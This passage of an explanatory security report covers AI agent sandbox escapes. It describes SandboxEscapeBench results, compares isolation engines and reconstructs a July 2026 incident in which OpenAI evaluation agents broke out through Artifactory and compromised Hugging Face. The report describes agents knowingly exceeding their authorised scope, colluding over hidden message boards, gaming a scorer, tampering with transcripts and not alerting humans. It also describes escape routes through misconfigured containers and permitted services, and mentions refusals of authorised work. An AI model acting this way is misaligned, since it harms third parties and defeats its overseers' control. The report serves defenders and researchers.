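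The agent gets a command line, internet access and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. Its prompt tells it to escape and gives it permission, but doesn't name the weakness. There is no active monitoring, so the agent has no reason to avoid detection. In the first test, each model had five trials per task, or 90 in total, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per trial.

Checking for the secret string is much more reliable than asking the agent whether it escaped. Marchand and colleagues reviewed failed trials of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and found claims of success in 87% of them.

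### The first results

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in 40% of trials at level 3, and no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's rates amount to 44 escapes, 14 of them at level 3, so it must have escaped in all 30 trials on the six easiest tasks. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at 16%.

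A low score doesn't always mean that a model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of trials, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its abilities as an agent, but its score may also be low because it often stopped early or refused. It stopped using its tools before reaching the token limit in 92% of the failures they examined, and about 46% of its trials contained language refusing the task, often until someone confirmed that the task was authorised. A different prompt might have produced a higher score.

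Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that identified the weakness. The hint greatly improved both models' results when they had few tokens, so finding the weakness was probably the main difficulty early in a trial. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Agents had no web search tool, though one might have helped them find similar information.

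### Reading a score of zero

Five failed trials can't show that an escape is beyond a model, just as a few clean runs can't show that a skill is safe. Marchand and colleagues express this kind of uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. If a model has no successes in *n* trials, the interval starts at 0 and ends at

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²),

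where *z* is 1.96. For five trials, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43%.

| Trials without a success | Highest rate in the interval |
|---|---|
| 5 (one task) | 43% |
| 25 (the five hardest tasks together) | 13% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

Combining the five hardest tasks narrows the interval, but the average can hide a serious weakness on one of them. A model that escaped 43% of the time on one task and never on the other four would average about 9%.

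The interval also applies only to the same model under the same conditions. Across the benchmark, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens raised it by a similar amount. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at one token limit doesn't rule out success at a higher one.

### The 2026 update

Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including the five that none of the earlier models had solved. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

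| Model | Escapes in 90 trials | Failed trials | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76 (84%) | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60 (67%) | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 (66%) | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 (64%) | 32 | 15 |

The agents caused the crashes themselves. Some of their attacks broke the container or the software running it, and others made the whole virtual machine unresponsive. After a crash, the agents could no longer run useful commands. Marchand and colleagues saw no such crashes in the first test, probably because the earlier models rarely got as far as the riskiest attacks.

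A crash counts as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is a fair way to count escapes, but it makes Mythos Preview's 84% escape rate a poor measure of its skill, since it escaped in every trial in which the sandbox kept working. A crash can also interrupt other work on the same machine. Defenders should investigate when a container or virtual machine fails while an agent is using it, because the failure could be the only obvious sign of an attempted escape.

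In the update, Marchand and colleagues change Opus 4.5's success rate from 49% to 56% without explaining why. Most likely, 49% is the share of trials that succeeded and 56% is the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 of 18 tasks is 56%. They may instead have left out 13 trials that errors interrupted, but if none of those succeeded, the rate would be 57%, not 56%.

If the first explanation is right, Mythos Preview's 100% should be compared with 56%, and its 84% with 49%. Both comparisons show a large improvement. The higher token limit may explain part of it, but it can't explain all of it, because the other three models in the table had the same limit and escaped in only about two thirds of their trials.

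### From the benchmark to real containers

The results are strong evidence that a misconfigured or unpatched container is a weak boundary. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, misconfigurations like those in the easier tasks can easily arise in developer tools, improvised test systems and quickly built prototypes. All the successful escapes in the first test used publicly known weaknesses, so correct settings and timely updates could have prevented them.

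A 2018 study by Lin and colleagues, which Marchand and colleagues cite, helps explain why settings matter so much. The kernel's security restrictions, such as limits on privileges and system calls, blocked 68% of the attacks that tried to gain higher privileges. Separating processes and resources, the more familiar function of a container, alone blocked only 22%. An administrator who gives a container full privileges to make a program work removes much of the more effective protection.

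The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents escape from well-maintained, monitored systems. For known weaknesses, that rate is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(the agent tries) × P(the container has a weakness) × P(the agent succeeds, given both).

SandboxEscapeBench sets the first two to 1 and estimates the third without defenders present. Mythos Preview's 84% score therefore doesn't mean it would escape from 84% of the containers companies use. The product also leaves out new flaws an agent might discover, which the benchmark doesn't test.

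The third probability could be higher or lower in practice. Marchand and colleagues used a fairly simple harness, and an agent with long-term memory or web search might do better. But security software might stop an agent before it succeeded. Many of the agents' actions, such as searching for unusual privileges or compiling attack code, would leave process and system call records. Running the same tasks with EDR software on would show how many escapes it detects, and whether it detects them before the agent reaches the host.

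### How the isolation engines compare

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products on one server with their default settings. Three use microVMs, one is gVisor, a user-space kernel, and one uses ordinary containers. The table shows some of the results. The second column counts the types of system call that reached the host's kernel during a small data-analysis job, and the third counts how many of 28 checks revealed information about the host. The fourth covers flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026, including potential escapes.

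| Product and engine | Types of system call | Checks that leaked | Published flaws (escapes) | Default version of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis, microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged since February 2025 |
| E2B, microVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) | 399 days since the last change, if self-hosted |
| Microsandbox, microVM (libkrun) | 25 | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
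| gVisor, user-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) | Updated continuously |
| Daytona, container (runc) | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) | Included the latest fixes |

MicroVMs isolate best and the container isolates worst by the first two measures. Daytona's leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which a program could use to recognise that machine later.

The sandboxes rank differently by another measure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov took 14 features that attackers have used in past escapes or to gain higher privileges, and tested how many a program in each sandbox could reach. The count was 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in Microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. These counts are hard to compare across types of sandbox because the same attack can have different effects. It reaches the host's kernel from an ordinary container, but may give control of only the guest in a microVM, where many of the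 features belong to the guest's own kernel.

The container's record of past flaws also looks better than it should because it leaves out flaws in the shared kernel. The four flaws listed for runc, the program that sets up Daytona's containers, don't include any of the about 3,500 Linux kernel flaws that researchers published during the two years. Most of those kernel flaws probably can't help anyone escape, but those that can are a much greater threat to a container's host than to a host protected by gVisor or a microVM.

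Both types of sandbox have flaws. Developers disclosed three escape-type flaws across Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor in 2026, although two are only potential escapes, with no published attack that reaches the host. gVisor had no escapes in the period, but it had three flaws, more than the one Lu and colleagues counted for this type of sandbox over ten years.

Microsandbox's engine, libkrun, has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat this as a sign of safety. The libkrun project has no fuzzer, a tool that finds bugs by feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs, and no academic study has examined its security. Perhaps nobody has looked hard enough to find its flaws. Similarly, a benchmark score of zero does not necessarily mean that a sandbox is safe.

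### Slow updates and weak defaults

An engine's developers usually release a fix on the day they publish a flaw, but users get it only when the product they run adopts the new version. The default versions in Arrakis and self-hosted E2B were more than a year old in May 2026, so they could not have included fixes released that year. These older versions may not have all the newer flaws, but an administrator can't assume that any particular flaw is absent. Daytona, which had the weakest type of isolation, was more up to date.

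SandboxEscapeBench suggests that such delays matter, because agents could often exploit known flaws in old software. However, it tested flaws in containers and Linux kernels, not in the software that runs a microVM.

According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, Daytona's code always starts containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's protections, and customers can't restore them without changing the source code. Escaping a privileged container is one of the three easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench. Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't try to escape from Daytona, and the outcome there might differ because Daytona runs its containers inside another container.

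Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking because customers face different risks. They assume a single customer running untrusted code on its own machines, and don't consider attacks between customers who share a service. They couldn't determine which Firecracker version E2B uses in its hosted service. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them.

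Operators can also undermine a sound engine by what they connect to it. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork could escape its virtual machine on a Mac through a flaw in the guest's kernel and a shared folder that gave access to the host's files (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*). The escape didn't require a failure in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines.

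SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* dates the Linux fix to mid-June, over a month before Accomplish AI's disclosure, although "zero-day" in the headline suggests that no fix existed. An update would have blocked this escape, but the shared folder would have remained a danger if another flaw appeared. The Next Web reports that Anthropic classed the finding as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version ran Cowork in the cloud by default, but people who ran it locally were still exposed unless they tightened its settings.

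Moving the agent off the user's computer limits what an escape can reach. Anthropic does this in claude.ai, where code runs on isolated servers and the agent's file system lasts for only one session. An agent that escaped gVisor there would still be a problem for Anthropic, but it would not reach the user's own files.

### Why a test environment must be stronger than its target

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that when researchers test how well an agent can attack software, the environment around the target must be more secure than the target itself. Otherwise, the agent may get a high score without solving the task by exploiting a flaw in the container, the scoring program or the store of answers. For example, an agent asked to find a subtle flaw in a well-tested encryption library might find it easier to escape from an average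 Linux container and read the answer.

This happened on a small scale while Marchand and colleagues were developing SandboxEscapeBench. Models found four unintended routes to the secret string. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed these routes and then checked the transcripts of successful escapes for any others. They also describe a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker service on the test system and used it to read protected files.

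Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which rely on the model's training to make it behave, from outer protections, which the environment enforces. They think current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and that this is a mistake when a test is meant to make the agent behave like an attacker. SandboxEscapeBench provides some support for this view, since models that refused at one point in a trial often went on to complete the escape.

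Their rule is difficult to apply literally because researchers have no single measure of security for both the target and the environment. It is hardest to satisfy when the target is very secure. A virtual machine is a sensible place to test a weakened container, but testing the virtual machine's own hypervisor might require a separate physical computer with no connection to anything important.

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a practical substitute: having agents attack the environment first. For instance, if an agent hasn't broken the environment after spending $10,000 on computation, the researchers would treat it as secure enough for tasks that cost less than that to solve. They acknowledge that this is no guarantee. Several attempts would be better than one, since even five failed trials are weak evidence. The test would also need repeating for each more capable model, because an environment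 that withstood Opus 4.5 might not withstand Mythos Preview.

They also recommend canaries, hidden random values in places an honest agent has no reason to read. If one appears in an agent's answer, researchers know the agent went somewhere it shouldn't have, and they can discard the score. A canary won't reveal an escape if the agent doesn't repeat it, so researchers also need to record tool use and file access from outside the agent's environment.

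### Official guidance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against relying on an ordinary container alone as a strong security boundary. Marchand and colleagues summarise its 2022 and 2024 guidance as recommending a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the program doesn't need. They also recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

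SandboxEscapeBench has this nested structure, although its inner containers are deliberately weak. For a working agent, the two layers also make monitoring easier, because security software can run in the virtual machine but outside the container and record the agent's individual processes from there. As with AgentSight, the software should send its records to another computer in case an escaped agent disables the software.

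The guidance on network access is as important as the guidance on the hypervisor. In one of the unintended routes in SandboxEscapeBench, the agent started by using its internet connection to download from a public website. A hypervisor doesn't prevent such downloads, and it would not by itself have prevented the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents got out through a network service they had permission to use.

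## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test, which it ran mostly on an experimental research model and partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

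The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet from 8 July. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, looking for material that would help with their tasks. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face, which distinguishes the case from GTG-1002 and similar intrusions.

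### What OpenAI noticed before the intrusion

OpenAI had several warnings before and after its agents entered Hugging Face. Hugging Face found the intrusion independently.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | None described |
| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep in the research environment | OpenAI investigated but let the evaluation continue |
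| 4–5 July | Artifactory outage, followed by an alert | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged a compromise | Hugging Face cut off the agents |
| 19 July | Alert for unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared evidence |

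A port sweep checks which network services respond, and it often precedes an attack. OpenAI's responders traced the 27 June sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like attackers, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise. A monitoring rule for such tests should therefore check whether the agent is scanning its assigned target or the surrounding research network, because a port sweep can be part of either a normal test or an escape.

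The decision proved harmful because agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before the alert, and they kept it for more than a week. Late on 4 July, their activity made the service unavailable. When an alert followed on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then removed a credential that many workloads had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog.

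This was a reasonable response to a compromised server, but the restarted evaluations still gave agents access to Artifactory. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents used it to reach an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later. Revoking credentials can lock out a human intruder, at least for a while, but here OpenAI itself launched new agents that looked for another way through.

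OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. But OpenAI's responders had found the board on 27 June, and another team had seen similar activity in May. The failure was therefore partly one of internal communication.

Smaller signs also appeared after the rebuild. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed on 6 July, and network controls refused an agent's direct connection on 9 July. OpenAI describes no alert for either. Failed connections can be common when agents install software, but analysts have a clear reason to investigate them in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet access.

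### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate possible attacks from routine activity in its security records, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A combination of signals led the company to discover the compromise, but it doesn't identify those signals or give the time of the first alert.

According to OpenAI's timeline, data from a Hugging Face production worker was first disclosed at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, so the agents had access for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests the earlier process was too slow, although the company doesn't say that an alert went unanswered.

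Established detection methods could have recognised much of the attack. Elastic matches the attack's stages to rules it already offered, which cover behaviour such as credential theft and movement between systems. This is useful guidance for defenders, but Elastic sells the rules and chose them after learning what had happened. The match doesn't show that the rules would have raised an alert early enough, or that an analyst would have noticed it among false alarms.

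The compromised workers received instructions through a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded their results there. This traffic would have been difficult to detect by destination alone, because a Hugging Face server contacting Hugging Face would not normally look suspicious. Its timing was more unusual, since the agents' program checked for new instructions every five seconds.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. It did not yet know which model was involved or who was running it.

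### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests (those concerning the accounts and permissions that programs use) from Artifactory's roles. The alert didn't depend on recognising a particular model or piece of malware.

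Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security software's own sensors. They also escaped from an Artifactory container through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw of the kind SandboxEscapeBench tests. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent captured the flag for its assigned task.

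OpenAI still had no evidence connecting this activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them.

Different attackers can steal the same credential, so this match alone was suggestive but inconclusive. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account, which together made the connection much stronger. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day.

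The case shows the value of exchanging indicators of compromise, which critics had wanted from Anthropic after GTG-1002. Hugging Face's first public disclosure contained none. If the company had found OpenAI's server address by 17 July, a private exchange that day could have connected the investigations three days earlier. Hugging Face may not have found the address by then, so it did not necessarily miss an opportunity.

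OpenAI's account of its own alerts also lacks independent confirmation. The outside investigation by staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did not cover OpenAI's response or the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI discloses decisions that reflect badly on it, which makes its account more believable, but it doesn't publish enough of its records for others to check its account.

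### Rebuilding about 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used during the attack, and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters.

A customer had probably rented that sandbox from Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI reports that agents took over the sandbox on 9 July and used it to reach other systems. Investigators therefore had something close to the attacker's command history, which victims rarely get. But such logs would miss actions that agents took through other routes, several of which OpenAI describes.

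The total of 17,613 actions also includes activity outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals as 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The first two days account for 28% of the total and came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Actions on those days mainly involved the sandbox escape, the outside base and reconnaissance.

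Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its description of the incident's duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about half of that time inside Hugging Face.

The reconstructed order of events depends on which records survived. Hugging Face dates the first recovered command run with administrator rights on an outside sandbox to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution in the Modal customer's sandbox to 08:30. If both times refer to the same sandbox, the timelines differ by about four and a half hours. "First" in either timeline is best read as the earliest action the company could confirm.

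Hugging Face gave the log to language-model agents, which put the events in order, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the days it would normally need.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, which required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The switch also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's systems.

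METR and Redwood's investigators faced the same obstacle with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the relevant safeguards for them. A provider can make exceptions for trusted investigators, but arranging one during an emergency may take too long. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model to run locally before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume their tools will accept real attack material.

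A local model solves the access problem, but its analysis may still be wrong. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include GLM-5.2's error rate. Text in attack logs can also mislead the model reading them, as with AgentSight, so investigators need to check important conclusions against the original events.

### What the transcripts added about motive

Hugging Face could see what the agents did but had to infer why. It concluded that they wanted to cheat on the evaluation by stealing the solutions. The agents' searches for benchmark files supported this conclusion, but those files could have served other purposes too.

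*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on better evidence: about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. It concludes that most of the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Many ExploitGym tasks appear impossible to solve as intended, because the specified flaw can't be used to capture the flag. Agents facing such tasks looked for other ways to pass. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the target programs. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they wanted details of the scorer that would help them fool it.

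The agents were wrong, because OpenAI had not included that check. They could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could not have discovered this.

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many sought both, but the main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or earlier attempts for around 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail and acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's explanation was incomplete but roughly correct.

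OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but the transcripts also showed that about 1,200 of them communicated through the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some took charge of particular jobs and assigned work to others. This differed from Hugging Face's earlier description of an agent framework operating across many short-lived sandboxes.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another continued partly because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

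This evidence rules out a simple misunderstanding by many of the agents. Their written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced them, but it shows that they often crossed boundaries they knew about.

### How far to trust the agents' records

A transcript usually helps investigators connect a model's request to its effects. In this incident, some agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines and interfered with the software that ran their commands. A transcript could then show one command when a different one had run, or show a false result.

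Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such tampering in 96 transcripts, about 7% of their dataset. All of these cases were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans. But a more successful attempt would have been harder to find.

This weakness affects any investigation that treats a transcript as proof of what a computer did. A separate record of system calls could show the command that actually ran, but only if the agent couldn't tamper with the monitor, as with AgentSight. Logs from Artifactory and Hugging Face provide another check because they record effects outside the agent's machine.

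Some of the transcripts were also incomplete. Containers occasionally reset and erased recent activity, and individual actions had no timestamps. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. From this, they estimated that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the message-board activity, although it captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

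OpenAI copied the message board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably didn't alter the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits over six days and received more than a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between datasets. Others tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they examined, which could make deceptive actions seem harmless.

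GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to protect other agents, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A second review by an unrelated model would reduce this conflict of interest, though it wouldn't remove ordinary errors. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

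### The reach of a permitted service

OpenAI had tried to limit the agents' internet access by giving them an internal source of packages, Artifactory. But Artifactory could fetch files from the internet, so agents that gained enough control over its requests could use it to reach other sites. Dubach describes this as an allowed dependency becoming a path to the internet.

An egress allowlist therefore doesn't give the full reach of a sandbox. Let *D* be the destinations the sandbox can contact directly, and let *R*(*s*) be everything that a permitted service *s* can contact. If an agent can take over services *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, its possible reach is

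*D* ∪ *R*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *R*(*s*ₙ).

The symbol ∪ means the union of the sets. The same calculation applies to each service, because a service may depend on others that can also be taken over. An allowlist with one entry can still give access to the whole internet if that entry is a package service that can connect to anything.

The agents extended their reach through several services, each of which had a legitimate purpose.

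| Service | Normal purpose | Use by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory at OpenAI | Supplying software packages | Exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| A customer's sandbox at Modal | Running security tests | Reaching other sites more easily and preparing the attack |
| An account at another storage company | Storing software files | Keeping credentials, results and malicious files |
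| Public Hugging Face datasets | Sharing data | Sending instructions to compromised workers and collecting results |

This goes further than the lesson Anthropic drew from Claude Cowork, which was about a permitted service's ordinary functions. An administrator also has to consider what the service could do if an attacker controlled it.

Patching Artifactory is necessary but gives limited assurance. OpenAI blocked one route through it on 5 and 6 July, and agents soon found another. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for a later version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Because such a complex service may have more flaws, administrators should also restrict what it can reach.

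For example, a package service could have no outgoing connections and hold only packages that an administrator had approved and downloaded beforehand. An agent that took it over could still damage the packages, but it couldn't use the service to reach the internet. But an evaluation would stop or fail if it needed a package that nobody had loaded.

Shared storage needs limits as well. The permissions for installing packages also let the agents create folders, so they could make their main message board by writing messages in folder names, without exploiting a security flaw. Giving each run its own copy of the service, or preventing agents from writing to it, would close that channel and stop one group of agents from leaving material for another. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a stolen signing key in Artifactory's storage and used it to regain administrator access,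 without needing any malware to remain on the server.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded on 20 July by disabling 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removing 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and blocking new ExploitGym runs. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main experimental model.

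The longer-term changes address several of the earlier failures, though some are still in progress.

| Problem | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Indirect internet access | High-risk agents get no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for certain tasks |
| Weak isolation | High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machines and the wider cluster |
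| Limited monitoring | More sensors on host computers, decoys that reveal intruders and regular tests of security controls |
| Unmonitored reasoning during research | Automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation |
| Warnings that didn't stop an evaluation | Staff on call at all hours, with a rule for pausing suspicious activity |
| Unclear responsibility | Defined levels of severity, named response teams and clearer authority to stop work |
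| Training that rewarded cheating | More checks for unsafe behaviour and attempts to exploit the scoring system |

OpenAI's staff are now expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system sends a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule may matter most, because staff had found strong evidence of a problem before the intrusion and still allowed the evaluations to run. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, it could have stopped the agents before they read the stored secrets.

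However, OpenAI describes this rule as applying to alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, while the alert on 19 July came from conventional security software. OpenAI is developing a wider protocol that also covers security signals, and is still building a tool to stop evaluations quickly across the company. It needs such a tool because it reported that all work on the affected model family was shut down by 23 July, then found another version running on 29 July.

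OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating and taking over systems. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying the incident, and it does not report a false alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, as in July, even a low rate could make the pause rule hard to sustain unless the monitor could group related alerts.

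### Misconfiguration or model behaviour

Some accounts of the incident emphasise ordinary security mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the techniques were familiar and only the speed and autonomy of the operator were new. It recommends established protections, such as isolating untrusted code and giving programs short-lived credentials with few permissions. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison (2026), says a customer had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's isolation did not fail.

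These facts support the argument that better security could have prevented the intrusion. But misconfiguration was only part of the cause. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and correct settings might not have stopped them. The design was also weak because OpenAI gave the agents a package service with a route to the internet.

OpenAI places more emphasis on the models' behaviour. It attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that encouraged agents to depart from their goals. Its version of ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents had earned rewards for cheating during training, and that their unauthorised probing of their surroundings had increased during one training run.

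A later OpenAI experiment shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. With the instructions and harness that OpenAI uses for its Codex product, the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the same model can behave very differently in another setting. However, the original instructions did tell agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

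Security failures let the agents get out, but the models' behaviour explains why they tried and why they continued after OpenAI closed the first route. A sandbox with no path to the internet would have protected Hugging Face from the same agents, so containment is the more dependable immediate remedy. However, better containment alone would not stop OpenAI's models from looking for other weaknesses.

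OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier is less convincing. The scale of the Hugging Face attack may have been unusual, but some of the behaviour behind it was not. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and a different internal model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues add that similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and cite a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cybersecurity tests.

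The outside investigation's scope did not include how training produced that behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas its staff and Redwood's researcher spent six days at OpenAI.
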